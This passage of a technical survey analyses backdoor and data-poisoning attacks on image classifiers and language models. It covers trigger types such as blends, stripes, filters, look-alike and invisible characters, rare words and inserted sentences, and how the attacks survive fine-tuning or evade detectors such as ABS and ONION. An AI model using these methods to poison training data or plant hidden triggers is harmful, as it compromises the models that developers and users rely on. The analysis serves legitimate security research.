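*Stealthy Backdoor Attack to Real-world Models in Android Apps* (2025) applies the same technique to models inside phone apps. It notes that the attacker's secret is the encoder and the string, whereas older attacks relied on one secret pattern.

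### Blends, and what the mask limits

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, considered an attacker who knows neither the model nor its training data and can only add a few pictures to the training set. The attacker could be an employee who helps collect photographs for a face recognition system that opens doors. When the trigger was a pattern, around 50 poisoned photographs in a training set of about 600,000 gave an ASR above 90%. That is less than 0.01% of the data, compared with 10% in the experiments on WaNet and hidden strings.

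Chen and colleagues used several kinds of pattern. Their opening example, a pair of reading glasses, covers few pixels and would belong in Class I. The blend attack that Tao and colleagues put in Class III mixes a cartoon or a random pattern into the whole picture, so the mask in the stamping formula is the same small number α at every pixel.

Tao and colleagues give α as at most 0.2. For all of Class III they take the largest value of the mask as the trigger's size, and this does limit the change to every pixel. Subtracting x from both sides of the stamping formula gives

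x′ − x = m × (δ − x)

If both x and δ lie between 0 and 1, they differ by at most 1, so no pixel can change by more than its mask value, and the largest change in the picture is at most the largest mask value. It reaches that limit only if the pattern is white where the picture is black, or the reverse, at a pixel where the mask is largest. If pixel values run from a to b instead, the limit is (b − a) times the mask value. On the common scale of 0 to 255, a mask value of 0.1 allows a change of up to 25.5.

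To compare with their own attack, Li and colleagues trained a model with a trigger made of a white square of 20 by 20 pixels, crossed by a line and mixed into the image at 10%. The largest change they measured was 23.4 on the 0-to-255 scale, just under the maximum of 25.5 that 10% mixing allows. They call this the blended attack, but the mask is zero outside the square, so the trigger also changes less than 1% of the pixels and would fit in Class I.

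The mask can still overstate the change, as it did for the four-pixel patch. Class II avoids this problem because Tao and colleagues measure its triggers by subtracting the original picture from the triggered one.

### Reflections and stripes

The reflection attack, which Yunfei Liu and colleagues published in 2020, makes a photograph look as if it was taken through a pane of glass that faintly reflects a second picture, such as a hallway. The formulas imitate common effects of glass, and Tao and colleagues treat them as a set of masks whose largest value is limited. Unlike an ordinary blend, which uses the same α everywhere, a reflection can be stronger in some parts of the picture than in others.

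SIG, by Mauro Barni, Kassem Kallas and Benedetta Tondi (2019), adds a wave that repeats across the picture and looks like faint vertical stripes. At column j of a picture that is w pixels wide, the wave adds

Δ × sin(2πfj / w)

to each pixel, where f is the number of waves across the picture and Δ is their height. No pixel changes by more than Δ, so the attack limits L-infinity directly.

Nguyen and Tran note that both attacks can leave every label correct. The attacker adds the trigger only to training pictures that already belong to the target class. Checking the labels therefore reveals no mistakes, but the model can still learn to associate stripes with that class. The attacker later adds stripes to a picture from another class to make the model misclassify it. Class III does not capture this difference from Chen and colleagues' attack because it covers only how the triggered picture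 differs from the clean one.

The size that Tao and colleagues assign to SIG is hard to reconcile with the original attack. Their preprint gives the original height as 20/255, or 0.078, and describes the mask as having this value at the peak of each stripe and zero where the picture is unchanged, which makes the trigger's size 0.078. Their conference version lists sizes of 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40 for the three Class III attacks. The 0.20 matches the largest α for blends, and the 0.40 appears to belong to SIG, which would make it five times the original. Even if SIG's size were 0.20, it would be two and a half times the original.

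They don't explain the difference. The choice of mask could explain part of it, because a wave adds a fixed amount to a pixel, while a mask mixes in a share of another color. Lightening a pixel from 0.80 to 0.878 by mixing in white requires a mask of 0.078 / 0.2 = 0.39, although the pixel changes by only 0.078. The search for inherent backdoors uses 0.40 as its limit, which allows much stronger stripes than the original attack used.

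### One change, two sizes

The L2 and L-infinity sizes of a change restrict each other. Let d be the list of changes and n the number of entries in it. Then

‖d‖∞ ≤ ‖d‖₂ ≤ √n × ‖d‖∞

The left half holds because L2 is the square root of a sum of squares that includes the square of the largest change. The right half holds because the sum has n terms, none larger than that square. The left half is an equality when only one entry changes, and the right half is an equality when all entries change by the same amount.

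The gap between the two can be very large. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has three numbers per pixel, so n is 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 and √n is about 388. Changing every entry by 0.02 gives an L-infinity of 0.02 and an L2 of 0.02 × 388, or about 7.8. Turning only 20 black pixels white changes 60 entries by 1, which gives nearly the same L2 (√60, or about 7.7) but an L-infinity of 1, the largest possible.

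An L-infinity limit also implies an L2 limit, but an L2 limit of 7.8 lets a single pixel change by any amount. Limiting the change in every entry to 0.2 guarantees an L2 change of at most 77.6. If Class II allowed L2 changes of 77.6, it would contain all of Class III with the 0.2 limit, so the two classes separate only if the Class II limit is tighter.

Li and colleagues' measurements make it possible to compare real triggers. They report the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a logarithmic measure of the average squared change. For pixel values from 0 to 1, it converts to L2 as follows:

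‖d‖₂ = √n × 10^(−PSNR/20)

Their PSNR for the hidden string on ImageNet is 27.2, which gives an L2 of about 17. The L2 is approximate because they averaged the PSNR over many pictures. The first three rows below come from their ImageNet measurements. The last two are calculations for a plain mid-grey picture of the same size, with a blended pattern of random values spread evenly between 0 and 1.

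| Trigger | Pixels changed | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| White 20 × 20 square, opaque | 0.8% | 20 | 0.92 |
| The same square mixed in at 10% | 0.8% | 2 | 0.09 |
| Hidden string | nearly all | 17 | 0.33 |
| Random pattern blended in at 20% | nearly all | 22 | 0.10 |
| SIG stripes of height 20/255 | nearly all | 22 | 0.08 |

Four of the five triggers have almost the same L2, although Tao and colleagues would put them in three different classes. An L2 limit of 23 would allow every trigger in the table, including the opaque patch. L-infinity separates them much better, since a limit of 0.15 would allow the blend and the stripes but exclude the hidden string and the opaque patch.

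The hidden string fits Class II better than Class III, since its L2 is the smallest of the three that cover the whole picture and some of its pixels change by a third of the full range. But the advantage in L2 is small and depends on the settings. Halving the height of the stripes would reduce their L2 to about 11, well below the string's. Tao and colleagues give L2 sizes of 6.22 and 15.39 for their two Class II triggers. Both are below 17, but the comparison assumes that they used pictures of the same size and the same 0-to-1 scale. Picture size matters because the same average change gives a seventh of the L2 on a CIFAR-10 picture, which has only 3,072 entries.

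L-infinity suits WaNet even less. Suppose a dark area of brightness 0.1 meets a bright area of 0.9 along a vertical edge running the full height of a 224-pixel picture. Moving the edge by half a pixel changes one column of pixels by 0.4, which gives an L2 of about 10. To keep the largest change below 0.1, the warp would have to move the edge by less than an eighth of a pixel. An attacker would be unlikely to set such a limit, because a slightly displaced edge still looks normal.

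However, neither attack in Class II sets an L2 limit. Nguyen and Tran limit how far pixels move, so distance in a space of shifts would describe their trigger more directly. Li and colleagues penalise L2 during training, as one of four terms, and accept whatever size results. The blend and SIG attackers choose their L-infinity limit in advance. This difference between the classes only concerns how the attacker designs the trigger.

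### Which changes people notice

Nguyen and Tran tested whether people could spot the triggers from both classes. For each attack, they mixed 25 traffic sign pictures with 25 triggered copies and asked 40 people which were genuine. They first told the participants how the attack worked and what to look for.

| Mistake | Patch | Blend | SIG | Reflection | WaNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triggered picture judged genuine | 8.7% | 1.4% | 2.7% | 2.3% | 38.6% |
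| Genuine picture judged triggered | 6.1% | 10.1% | 2.6% | 13.1% | 17.4% |

Participants recognised at least 97% of the pictures with a Class III trigger. They missed patches more often, even though a patch changes some pixels completely. Warps were much harder to spot, but participants still caught 61.4% of them, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They sometimes recognised a warp because a round sign wasn't quite round.

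Nguyen and Tran made the triggered pictures for the rival attacks themselves, which weakens the comparison, because a fainter blend or fainter stripes would have fooled more people. The test also does not show that Class III triggers fail Tao and colleagues' condition on human perception, because that condition only requires people to recognise the sign, and nobody asked the participants to name it. The test is evidence against the idea that a small L-infinity makes a trigger hard to see.

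The faint white square in Li and colleagues' experiment is a harder case for all three distances. It changes the image less than the hidden string does in L0, L2 and L-infinity, yet they call the square still quite obvious, especially on dark backgrounds, and the pictures from their own attack natural. They were judging their own attack and didn't test whether other people agreed. But the mixing formula supports their remark about dark backgrounds, since white mixed in at 10% lightens a black pixel by 0.1 and a nearly white one hardly at all. A square also has straight edges, which none of the three distances takes into account.

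The encoder's training may explain why a larger change could look more natural. Its LPIPS term compares the activations the two pictures produce inside a network, so Li and colleagues limited the change in a feature space as well as in pixel space. The invisible attack could therefore arguably be placed in Class IV, with the attacks that Tao and colleagues measure by their features.

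## Photo filters and generated styles

Class IV contains the filter attack and DFST, which recolour the whole picture but leave the objects recognisable. Tao and colleagues write that pixel distances can't measure such changes accurately, so they compare the features of the original and recoloured pictures instead.

A filter that raises the red value of every pixel in a 224-by-224 photograph by 0.2 and lowers the blue value by 0.2 has an L0 of 100%. It changes 100,352 numbers, so its L2 is 0.2 × √100,352, or about 63, nearly three times the L2 of the stripes or the random blend. An L2 limit of 63 would also let an attacker paint a 36-by-36-pixel white square over a black object, which could hide a small object completely.

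L-infinity is also a poor way to limit a filter that turns pictures black and white. The usual brightness formula turns a pure red pixel, (1, 0, 0), into a grey of about 0.3, so its red value falls by about 0.7. An L-infinity limit that allows this change also lets an attacker replace any picture with a blank grey rectangle, because setting every value to 0.5 changes none of them by more than 0.5.

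### Features and style

A feature is a number that a network computes from its input. Image networks usually start with a convolutional layer, which applies the same small set of weights, called a kernel, at every position. For example, a kernel that subtracts each pixel from its right-hand neighbour detects vertical edges. For the row of pixels (0.2, 0.2, 0.8, 0.8), it gives the features (0, 0.6, 0), with the 0.6 at the edge. Later layers combine these numbers into features that respond to textures or parts of objects, and a stack of such layers is called an encoder.

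If a filter lightens every pixel in the row by 0.1, the pixels become (0.3, 0.3, 0.9, 0.9), but the edge features are still (0, 0.6, 0). The distance between the original and filtered rows in this feature space is therefore zero.

The style space is coarser because it keeps only the mean and standard deviation of the pixels or of the activations (the numbers a layer computes). For the edge kernel, these describe the average strength of the edges and how much it varies, but not where the edges are.

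### Instagram filters

Liu, Lee and colleagues (2019) used two Instagram filters as triggers in *ABS*, the paper that introduced the ABS scanner. The Nashville filter makes a picture yellowish and increases its contrast, like a photograph from the 1980s. The Gotham filter makes a picture black and white, with high contrast and a bluish undertone.

The attack is ordinary data poisoning with filtered images. Liu and colleagues poisoned 1%, 9% or 50% of the training data for models trained on CIFAR-10 and traffic signs, and also attacked one ImageNet design. Across the two filters, they attacked 44 models in total. They report an attack success rate of 99% with no loss of accuracy.

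TrojAI, IARPA's series of detection contests, also uses filters as triggers. *TAD* (2021), a paper on detecting backdoors, contrasts these filters with polygon triggers, which replace only the pixels in one region.

Filters are simple enough to imitate. Liu and colleagues computed each new pixel from the old one and the largest, smallest and average values around it, and searched for weights that would activate the backdoor. For every model design, the imitations sent an average of at least 90% of test pictures to the target class.

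### A generated sunrise

Cheng, Liu and colleagues designed DFST to be harder to detect than a filter (*Deep Feature Space Trojan Attack of Neural Networks by Controlled Detoxification*, 2020). The original attack adds the sunrise look with a CycleGAN, though Tao and colleagues call the network a style-GAN. A CycleGAN translates pictures from one collection into the style of another, without needing pairs that show the same scene in both styles.

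One collection was a sample of the classifier's own training images, and the other was 250 sunrise photographs from a public weather dataset. Cheng and colleagues trained two generators, one that adds the sunrise look and one that removes it, together with two discriminators that judge whether a picture belongs to a given collection. The generators' loss has three parts:

- an adversarial loss, which is low when the discriminators mistake generated pictures for real ones
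- a cycle loss, usually with weight 10, which measures how far a picture differs from the original after passing through both generators
- an identity loss, usually with weight 1, which measures how much a generator changes a picture that already has the style it produces.

The cycle loss discourages the first generator from replacing a dog with an arbitrary sunrise, because the second generator couldn't then recover the dog. But the second generator might recover the dog from details that people can't see, just as a network can read the string hidden by the invisible attack, so a low cycle loss doesn't prove that people still see the dog.

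The attacker keeps the sunrise generator secret and activates the backdoor by passing a picture through it. The generator is an encoder followed by a decoder, which fits Tao and colleagues' description of a change in latent space, but the attacker never edits the features by hand.

Both papers call their attacks feature-space attacks because the change in the pixels varies from picture to picture. A fixed sticker would also count by that definition, since a white sticker changes a dark pixel more than a light one. Cheng and colleagues accept this and describe existing pixel attacks as feature-space attacks. Tao and colleagues' category is narrower because it depends on where one measures the change.

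### Controlled detoxification

When Cheng and colleagues simply poisoned the training data with sunrise pictures, a model could learn a shortcut. A purplish tint alone was then enough to activate the backdoor, and ABS could recover the tint. Lin and colleagues had a similar problem with seams, as Nguyen and Tran did with traces of warping. All of them solved it by adding training pictures that contain the shortcut but have the correct label. Cheng and colleagues' version, controlled detoxification, also finds the shortcut automatically:

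1. Poison the training data until clean accuracy and ASR are both high. On CIFAR-10 this took sunrise versions of 2% of the training images.
2. Compare each neuron's activation on clean pictures and on their sunrise versions. A neuron counts as compromised if the rise is large relative to both its own clean activation and the highest activation in its layer.
3. Train a small network, the feature injector, to alter clean pictures so that they strongly activate the compromised neurons and produce the target class. The other neurons should change little, and the picture should still look similar.
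4. Add the altered pictures to the training set with their correct labels, and retrain the model.
5. Repeat the poisoning and detoxification until the injector finds no more simple features or the computing budget runs out.

Cheng and colleagues measure the similarity in step 3 with SSIM, a score that compares the structure of two pictures. They rejected pixel norms because changes to a whole picture give very large norms even when the two pictures look alike to people.

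The first two rounds of detoxification mainly removed colour filters, and the features found in the third were more complex. ABS detected five of the nine poisoned models before detoxification and none afterwards. The attack needs full control of the training but little compute. On one graphics card, the CycleGAN took about five hours and detoxification took at most two and a half.

| Images | Clean accuracy before poisoning | Clean accuracy after poisoning | ASR after poisoning | ASR after detoxification |
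|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (three models) | 91.4–92.5% | 91.6–93.0% | 97.8–98.5% | 97.0–99.9% |
| Traffic signs (three models) | 96.3–97.3% | 96.6–96.9% | 98.9–99.9% | 98.0–98.8% |
| Faces (two models) | 81.9–83.1% | 79.4–80.7% | 85.2–92.0% | – |
| ImageNet, ten classes (one model) | 91.2% | 90.4% | 99.0% | – |

The last column comes from a separate robustness experiment on the six small-image models. The attack was weakest on faces, where it also lowered clean accuracy by about two and a half points.

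Cheng and colleagues tested whether sunrise pictures keep their original class by giving them to untampered models, which classified 55% to 88% correctly. For pictures with an Instagram filter, the range was 16% to 68%. The researchers attribute the errors on sunrise pictures to the models never having seen that style in training. That is plausible, but it makes an untampered model a poor substitute for a human judge. The 16% came from a traffic sign model, and people would surely recognise more than 16% of filtered signs.

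### One template for both attacks

Tao and colleagues describe both attacks with one template:

g(x) = Decoder(conv(Encoder(x)))

The encoder turns the picture into features, a convolutional layer recombines them, and the decoder turns the result back into a picture. The encoder and decoder are ready-made, and the same pair can be used for many models, so only the weights of the convolutional layer determine the trigger.

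For filters, the convolution works directly on the pixels. If its kernel covers one pixel, each new colour value is a weighted sum of the old red, green and blue values plus a constant, so the convolution has 12 parameters, four for each colour. Using the same weights for all three colours gives a black and white picture, and a larger constant for blue adds a blue undertone like the Gotham filter's. For DFST, the convolution works on the encoder's features, so it can also change textures.

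With L2 as the distance, the general bound on the change becomes

‖h(g(x)) − h(x)‖₂ ≤ β

Here h is typically a second ready-made encoder. Even if the convolution changes nothing, the decoder rarely rebuilds the picture exactly, so reconstruction errors may use up part of β.

Neither attack was designed around this bound. Liu and colleagues used existing filters, and the loss for the sunrise generator contains no L2 distance between features. As with Class II, Tao and colleagues chose L2 to measure attacks that had been designed with other limits, though in this case partly by the same people.

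Tao and colleagues give sizes of 1.00 and 1.93 for the two Class IV triggers. These are distances in feature space, so they depend on the encoder. Doubling every feature would double the distance between two pictures without changing either one. The sizes also can't be compared with the Class II sizes of 6.22 and 15.39, which are measured in pixel space, so the smaller numbers don't show that the Class IV triggers are subtler.

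### What the encoder has to keep

Shuffling the pixels of a photograph destroys it but leaves the distance in style space at zero. The three rules for a distance allow this because they apply to points in the regulation space, and h sends the original and shuffled pictures to the same point.

The row of four pixels shows how misleading the result can be. The table gives L2 distances from the original, (0.2, 0.2, 0.8, 0.8):

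| Change | New row | Distance in pixels | Distance in mean and standard deviation | Distance in edge features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lighten by 0.1 | (0.3, 0.3, 0.9, 0.9) | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Shuffle | (0.2, 0.8, 0.2, 0.8) | 0.85 | 0 | 1.47 |

The harmless change is larger than the destructive shuffling when measured by mean and standard deviation. Measuring edge features gives the correct order, because shuffling creates new edges.

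The template rules out some changes that the bound allows. A convolution applies the same weights everywhere, so a small kernel can't scatter pixels across the picture. But it can turn a picture into its negative by replacing every value v with 1 − v. If the mean is 0.5, the negative has the same mean and standard deviation as the original, so the distance is again zero. People can still recognise many objects in a negative, but a red traffic light would turn cyan.

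A richer encoder detects shuffled pixels, even if h keeps only the mean and standard deviation of its activations, as long as those activations respond to edges and textures. It may not detect shuffled tiles. If a 224-by-224 photograph of a face is cut into 16 square tiles and the tiles are rearranged, the eyes and mouth end up in the wrong places. But only 3 of the 223 pairs of neighbouring pixels in each row lie across a cut, so the overall edge statistics may change very little. Features that cover larger areas would register more of the damage.

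Keeping each feature's position would reveal the rearranged tiles, but it would also produce a large distance when the whole face moves a few pixels to the left, which people would hardly notice. The encoder's output should stay nearly the same under changes in lighting and small movements, but differ when shape or arrangement changes. Which changes should affect it also depends on the task, since colour matters more for recognising traffic lights than dogs. Choosing h well therefore requires much of the knowledge about human perception that the distance was supposed to replace.

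More features also don't make an encoder reliable on pictures designed to mislead it. A ready-made encoder is usually a trained network, and Tao and colleagues' main finding is that normally trained networks have weaknesses that a search can exploit. Their search looks for changes that mislead the classifier while keeping the distance measured by h small. It could stay within the bound by exploiting a weakness in h, using a change that is obvious to people but barely affects the encoder's features.

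## Odd characters, inserted words and inserted sentences

Words cannot be changed by small numerical amounts, as pixels can. Chen, Salem and colleagues (2020) point out in *BadNL* that adding 0.5 to the word "movie" means nothing. Even adding one letter can change the meaning a great deal, as when "not" becomes "knot". An image attacker can put a patch in a corner, where it does little harm, but it is hard to tell which part of a text matters least.

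Texts also vary in length, while most image classifiers take pictures of one fixed size. Tao and colleagues therefore need two formulas for these attacks. Replacement uses the stamping formula from the image attacks, with x now a list of characters or words. The mask m is 1 where the attacker replaces an entry and 0 elsewhere. Values in between have no meaning, so there is no textual version of a faint blend. The other formula is for insertion:

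x′ = x ⊕ δ

The symbol ⊕ means that the attacker inserts the trigger text δ at a random position in x. The image attacks have no equivalent operation, because inserting text leaves all the original words in place, whereas a sticker covers part of the photograph.

Take a short film review, "The plot is slow and the jokes fall flat." The attacker wants a classifier to call it favourable.

| Attack | Triggered review | Size |
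|---|---|---|
| Look-alike characters | The plot is slow and the jokes fall flat. (The letters of "The" come from other alphabets.) | 3 characters |
| Zero-width character | The plot is slow and the jokes fall flat. (An invisible character is inside "flat".) | 1 character |
| Weight poisoning | The plot is cf slow and the jokes fall flat. | 1 word |
| InsertSent, SOS | The plot is slow and the jokes fall flat. I watched this 3D movie last weekend. | 7 words |
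| TrojanLM | The plot is slow and the jokes fall flat. By the last turn I was watching the window. | 9 words |

### Characters that look normal

Unicode, the standard list of numbers that computers use to store characters, contains many characters that look alike. For example, the Latin "e" and a Cyrillic letter that looks the same have different numbers. In *Hidden Backdoors in Human-Centric Language Models* (2021), Li, Liu and colleagues use such look-alikes as triggers.

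The attack exploits the tokeniser, the program that cuts a text into tokens before the model processes it. A tokeniser usually breaks an unfamiliar word into familiar pieces. If look-alike characters make this impossible, it replaces the whole word with a single "unknown" token. A person still reads "The", but the model receives the unknown token and can learn to associate it with the target class.

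Li and colleagues tested this on a detector of toxic comments. They fine-tuned BERT, a language model already trained on a large amount of text, on 90% of a set of 32,450 comments, half of them toxic. They put look-alike characters into some toxic comments and labelled them harmless. With 3% of the training data poisoned, replacing one character at the start of a comment gave an ASR of 83.7%, and replacing four gave 99.5%. With a three-character trigger, poisoning only 87 comments, or 0.3% of the training data, gave an ASR of 97.9%. The detector's performance on clean comments hardly changed.

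Chen and colleagues instead insert invisible characters. They use 24 zero-width Unicode characters and 31 control characters, which once gave instructions to machines such as printers. A word containing a zero-width character also becomes an unknown token. With the trigger at the end of the text, the ASR was 99.9% on IMDb film reviews, 99.3% on Amazon reviews and 100% on SST-5, a set of single sentences from film reviews in five classes. For these results, they added a poisoned copy of every training text, so half of the enlarged training set was poisoned. On SST-5, poisoning 3% was enough for an ASR of 98.9%.

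A count of characters doesn't distinguish an invisible character from an obvious misspelling. Chen and colleagues also tried misspellings, such as "ideal" for "ideas", and asked ten people to rate how well each of seven kinds of trigger preserved the meaning of a text. Invisible characters scored highest, 81.8% above misspellings. But Sentence-BERT, a network that measures similarity in meaning, gave the character triggers the lowest similarity. Chen and colleagues suggest this is because Sentence-BERT can't assign a meaning to the altered words.

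The network responds differently from people because it processes the stored characters, whereas people see the displayed text. Tao and colleagues' scheme could account for this by using a different regulation space. If h turned each text into an image of how it looks on screen, adding an invisible character would produce a distance of zero. But "not" and "knot" would also be close in that space, so this would solve only part of the problem.

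Both attacks are easy to stop once a defender knows about them. Li and colleagues concede that a check for invalid words can filter out look-alike characters, although it may also delete legitimate symbols in mathematical formulas.

### A rare word that survives retraining

Many developers download a pre-trained language model and fine-tune it on their own data. In *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* (2020), Kurita, Michel and Neubig consider an attacker who publishes a poisoned model. The victim then fine-tunes it on clean data, which may erase the backdoor.

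Let L_P be the loss on triggered texts with the target label, and L_FT the loss that the victim minimises. A fine-tuning step with step size η moves the weights in the direction that reduces L_FT, and changes L_P by about

−η × (∇L_P · ∇L_FT)

The gradient ∇ gives the direction in which each loss rises fastest. If the two gradients point in roughly opposite directions, their product is negative, so L_P rises and the backdoor weakens. Kurita and colleagues therefore train the poisoned weights θ to minimise

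L_P(θ) + λ × max(0, −∇L_P(θ) · ∇L_FT(θ))

RIPPLe adds a term that penalises weights at which the two losses conflict, and λ sets the size of the penalty. An attacker without the victim's data can estimate L_FT from a similar dataset.

RIPPLES, the full attack, adds a step called embedding surgery. A language model uses a table to convert each token into a list of numbers, its embedding. Before the poisoning, the attacker replaces the embedding of a trigger word such as "cf" with the average embedding of ten words that indicate the target class, such as "great" and "amazing" for favourable reviews. The victim's data will rarely contain "cf", so fine-tuning hardly changes its embedding. A common word would be a poor trigger because ordinary texts would activate the backdoor and fine-tuning would probably overwrite it.

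Kurita and colleagues used "cf", "mn", "bb", "tq" and "mb" as triggers. The table shows the results on SST-2, a set of favourable and unfavourable sentences from film reviews, after the victim fine-tuned BERT.

| Attacker's data | Plain poisoning: ASR | Plain poisoning: clean accuracy | RIPPLES: ASR | RIPPLES: clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the victim's | 100% | 91.5% | 100% | 92.3% |
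| IMDb reviews | 14.5% | 83.1% | 100% | 92.2% |
| Yelp reviews | 100% | 90.8% | 100% | 92.3% |
| Amazon reviews | 100% | 91.4% | 100% | 92.4% |

A clean model had an accuracy of 92.9% and put 4.2% of the triggered sentences in the target class. These five words therefore rarely misled it, although other words do mislead clean models. Plain poisoning survived fine-tuning in three of the four cases, so in those cases RIPPLES mainly raised clean accuracy, by about one point. RIPPLe without embedding surgery also had an ASR of at least 99.8% in every case, so these results are little evidence that the surgery was necessary.

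Kurita and colleagues inserted more words into longer texts. They inserted one into film review sentences, which average 11 words, three into social media posts averaging 32 words, and 30 into emails averaging 328 words. The counts differ by up to thirtyfold, but each trigger adds about 9% to the length of the text. Tao and colleagues measure patches as a share of the picture but text triggers by the number of words, so a fixed limit on text triggers is much stricter for long texts than for short ones.

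Tao and colleagues also place *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2021) in the weight poisoning group. The attack poisons the model layer by layer to plant a deeper backdoor that fine-tuning is less likely to erase. Its trigger is a combination of words, which makes it harder to find.

### Whole sentences

Anyone who reads "The plot is cf slow" will notice the stray "cf". InsertSent, which Jiazhu Dai, Chuanshuai Chen and Yufeng Li published in 2019, uses a neutral sentence as the trigger instead. The attacker inserts the same sentence into some of the training texts and gives those texts the target label. Chen and colleagues tested a similar trigger, the sentence "practice makes perfect", and report that their fixed triggers reached an ASR of 100% with only 2% of the SST-5 data poisoned.

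According to Tao and colleagues, a model trained this way may learn only part of the sentence. The word "weekend" might then be enough to activate the backdoor, so an honest reviewer who mentions going to the cinema at the weekend could activate it by accident. In that case, the smallest working trigger is one word, although the attacker inserted seven.

SOS, by Wenkai Yang and colleagues (2021), prevents this with negative augmentation. *Defending Against Stealthy Backdoor Attacks* (2022) describes the method for a trigger of n words. The attacker gives the target label to texts that contain all n words and keeps the correct labels on texts that contain only n − 1 of them. If the trigger words are "watched", "movie" and "weekend", a text with only two of them should get its normal classification. Like RIPPLES, SOS changes the embeddings of the trigger words.

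The texts with incomplete triggers have to come from both the target class and other classes. *A Survey on Backdoor Attack and Defense in Natural Language Processing* (2022) explains that this stops the incomplete trigger from becoming a new backdoor. If all these texts were negative reviews, for example, the model could learn that "watched" and "movie" together indicate a negative review. The input-aware, composite and WaNet attacks use the same method to stop image models from learning shortcuts.

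A fixed sentence also looks suspicious when it appears in hundreds of reviews. TrojanLM, by Xinyang Zhang and colleagues (2021), fixes only a few trigger words, such as "window" and "turn". A language model then writes a sentence around them to fit each text. A review of a slow film might get a sentence about watching the window, and a review of a car chase might get one about a sharp turn and a broken window.

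Lyu (2025), in *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models*, tested TrojanLM and RIPPLES on BERT with an extra loss that concentrates the model's attention on the trigger. Attention weights determine how much each token affects the model's representation of the others. With this loss, both attacks had an ASR of almost 100% at every share of poisoned data Lyu tried. The original attacks probably have a lower ASR, because the extra loss raised it in almost every setting.

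Li and colleagues' second attack doesn't use fixed words. It gives each comment a new ending written by a language model, and the classifier learns to recognise machine-written text. They report an ASR of at least 97% with 3% of the training data poisoned. Some of the endings contained insults, but the classifier still labelled the comments harmless. Tao and colleagues' table includes only the look-alike attack from this paper. The generated endings would be hard to place in the table because the number of new words doesn't describe what the classifier detects.

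### L0 as an edit distance

Tao and colleagues put all the character and word attacks in the table under L0, the number of entries that differ between the clean and the triggered input. This works for replacement, where both texts have the same number of entries, but not for insertion, because a list of nine words can't be subtracted from a list of ten.

Comparing the texts position by position, and counting the extra position as a difference, would make the size of the same trigger depend on where the attacker put it. Inserting "cf" after "is" moves every later word one place to the right, so seven positions differ. Inserting it at the start changes all ten positions, and inserting it at the end changes one.

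Tao and colleagues avoid this by counting the inserted words. That number is an edit distance, the smallest number of word insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into the other. If a trigger adds seven words, the distance is seven, because seven insertions are enough and each operation changes the length by at most one word.

Edit distance satisfies the three rules that Tao and colleagues set for a metric:

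- If it takes no edits to turn one text into another, the texts are identical.
- Reversing the edits leads back to the original text. Each insertion becomes a deletion, so the distance is the same in both directions.
- Editing text a into b and then b into c is one way of turning a into c. The shortest way can't need more edits.

The second rule requires deletions to count, even though none of these attacks deletes a word. If only insertions counted, the longer text could not be turned back into the shorter one.

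Calling the column "edit distance" instead of L0 therefore lets the character and word groups keep all their members. The name also suits one of the original attacks better, because Chen and colleagues rejected any altered word more than three character edits from the original. The ASR rose from 71.8% at an edit distance of one to 99.6% at three when the trigger was made of invisible characters in the middle of IMDb reviews.

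The unit used to count edits still matters. Inserting "cf" and a space takes three character edits, as does replacing the letters of "The" with look-alikes. A limit of three character edits for the whole text would allow both triggers, although Tao and colleagues put them in different rows. Inserting the sentence about the 3D movie takes 38 character edits, including spaces and the full stop.

### One strange word or nine normal ones

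A small edit distance doesn't guarantee that a text keeps its meaning. Inserting "not" before "slow" takes one edit and changes what the review says about the plot. Inserting the sentence about the 3D movie takes seven word edits but leaves the reviewer's opinion unchanged.

Edit distance is an even worse measure of how noticeable a trigger is. In their preprint, Tao and colleagues treat smaller triggers as stealthier, but "cf" stands out more than a fluent sentence of nine words. Perplexity shows the difference. For a text of m words to which a language model gives the probability P, it is

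P^(−1/m)

If the model gives each of the nine words in the review a probability of 0.1, the perplexity is 10. Adding "cf" with a probability of one in a million raises the perplexity to about 32 if the other probabilities stay the same. Adding a nine-word sentence instead, whose words each have a probability of 0.1, leaves it at 10.

*Triggerless Backdoor Attack for NLP Tasks with Clean Labels* (2021) reports that ONION, a perplexity-based defence, works well against rare-word triggers such as those of RIPPLES. The attacker faces a trade-off, because the strangeness that exposes a rare word to such a defence also makes it easy for the classifier to learn. In the experiments in *Backdoor Attacks with Input-unique Triggers in NLP* (2023), RIPPLe had the highest ASR of the attacks compared, but it sacrificed fluency and stealth.

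Neither perplexity nor edit distance detects when the same sentence is repeated across many reviews, because perplexity scores a single text and edit distance compares one clean text with one triggered text.

These attacks still meet Tao and colleagues' condition on human perception, because readers can still tell that an unfavourable review is unfavourable when "cf" is added to it. Limiting the number of inserted words is a reasonable, if imperfect, way to preserve the meaning, but that number shouldn't be used to rank triggers by stealth.

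### Models that write text

For a model that writes text, an attacker can choose a target output instead of a target class. Chen and colleagues poisoned an English-to-German translation model so that it added a chosen German phrase whenever the trigger appeared and translated the rest as usual. With invisible characters as the trigger, the ASR was above 90% when more than 0.6% of the fine-tuning data was poisoned. Li and colleagues attacked a question-answering model that had already been trained on 92,024 examples, and 27 poisoned examples were enough for an ASR of 91.1%.

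Attackers can plant poisoned documents on websites and wait for developers of large language models to collect them as training data. Earlier studies of this kind of attack assumed that the attacker controls a certain percentage of the training data, which would make larger models harder to poison. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, with more text for larger models. They found that the number of poisoned documents needed stayed nearly constant across these sizes. If the attacker had needed a fixed percentage, the largest training set would have required about 43 times as many poisoned documents as the smallest.

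Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. The percentages in much of the backdoor literature are therefore hard to compare, because the same number of poisoned examples is a large share of a small dataset and a tiny share of a large one. The counts are often low, such as 87 comments for the toxicity detector, 27 questions for the question-answering model and about 50 photographs for the early attack on face recognition. These experiments differ too much in models and triggers to show that the number is constant across tasks. Souly and colleagues also tested models only up to 13 billion parameters, so applying their result to much larger models is an extrapolation.

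## Synonyms, sentence templates and writing styles

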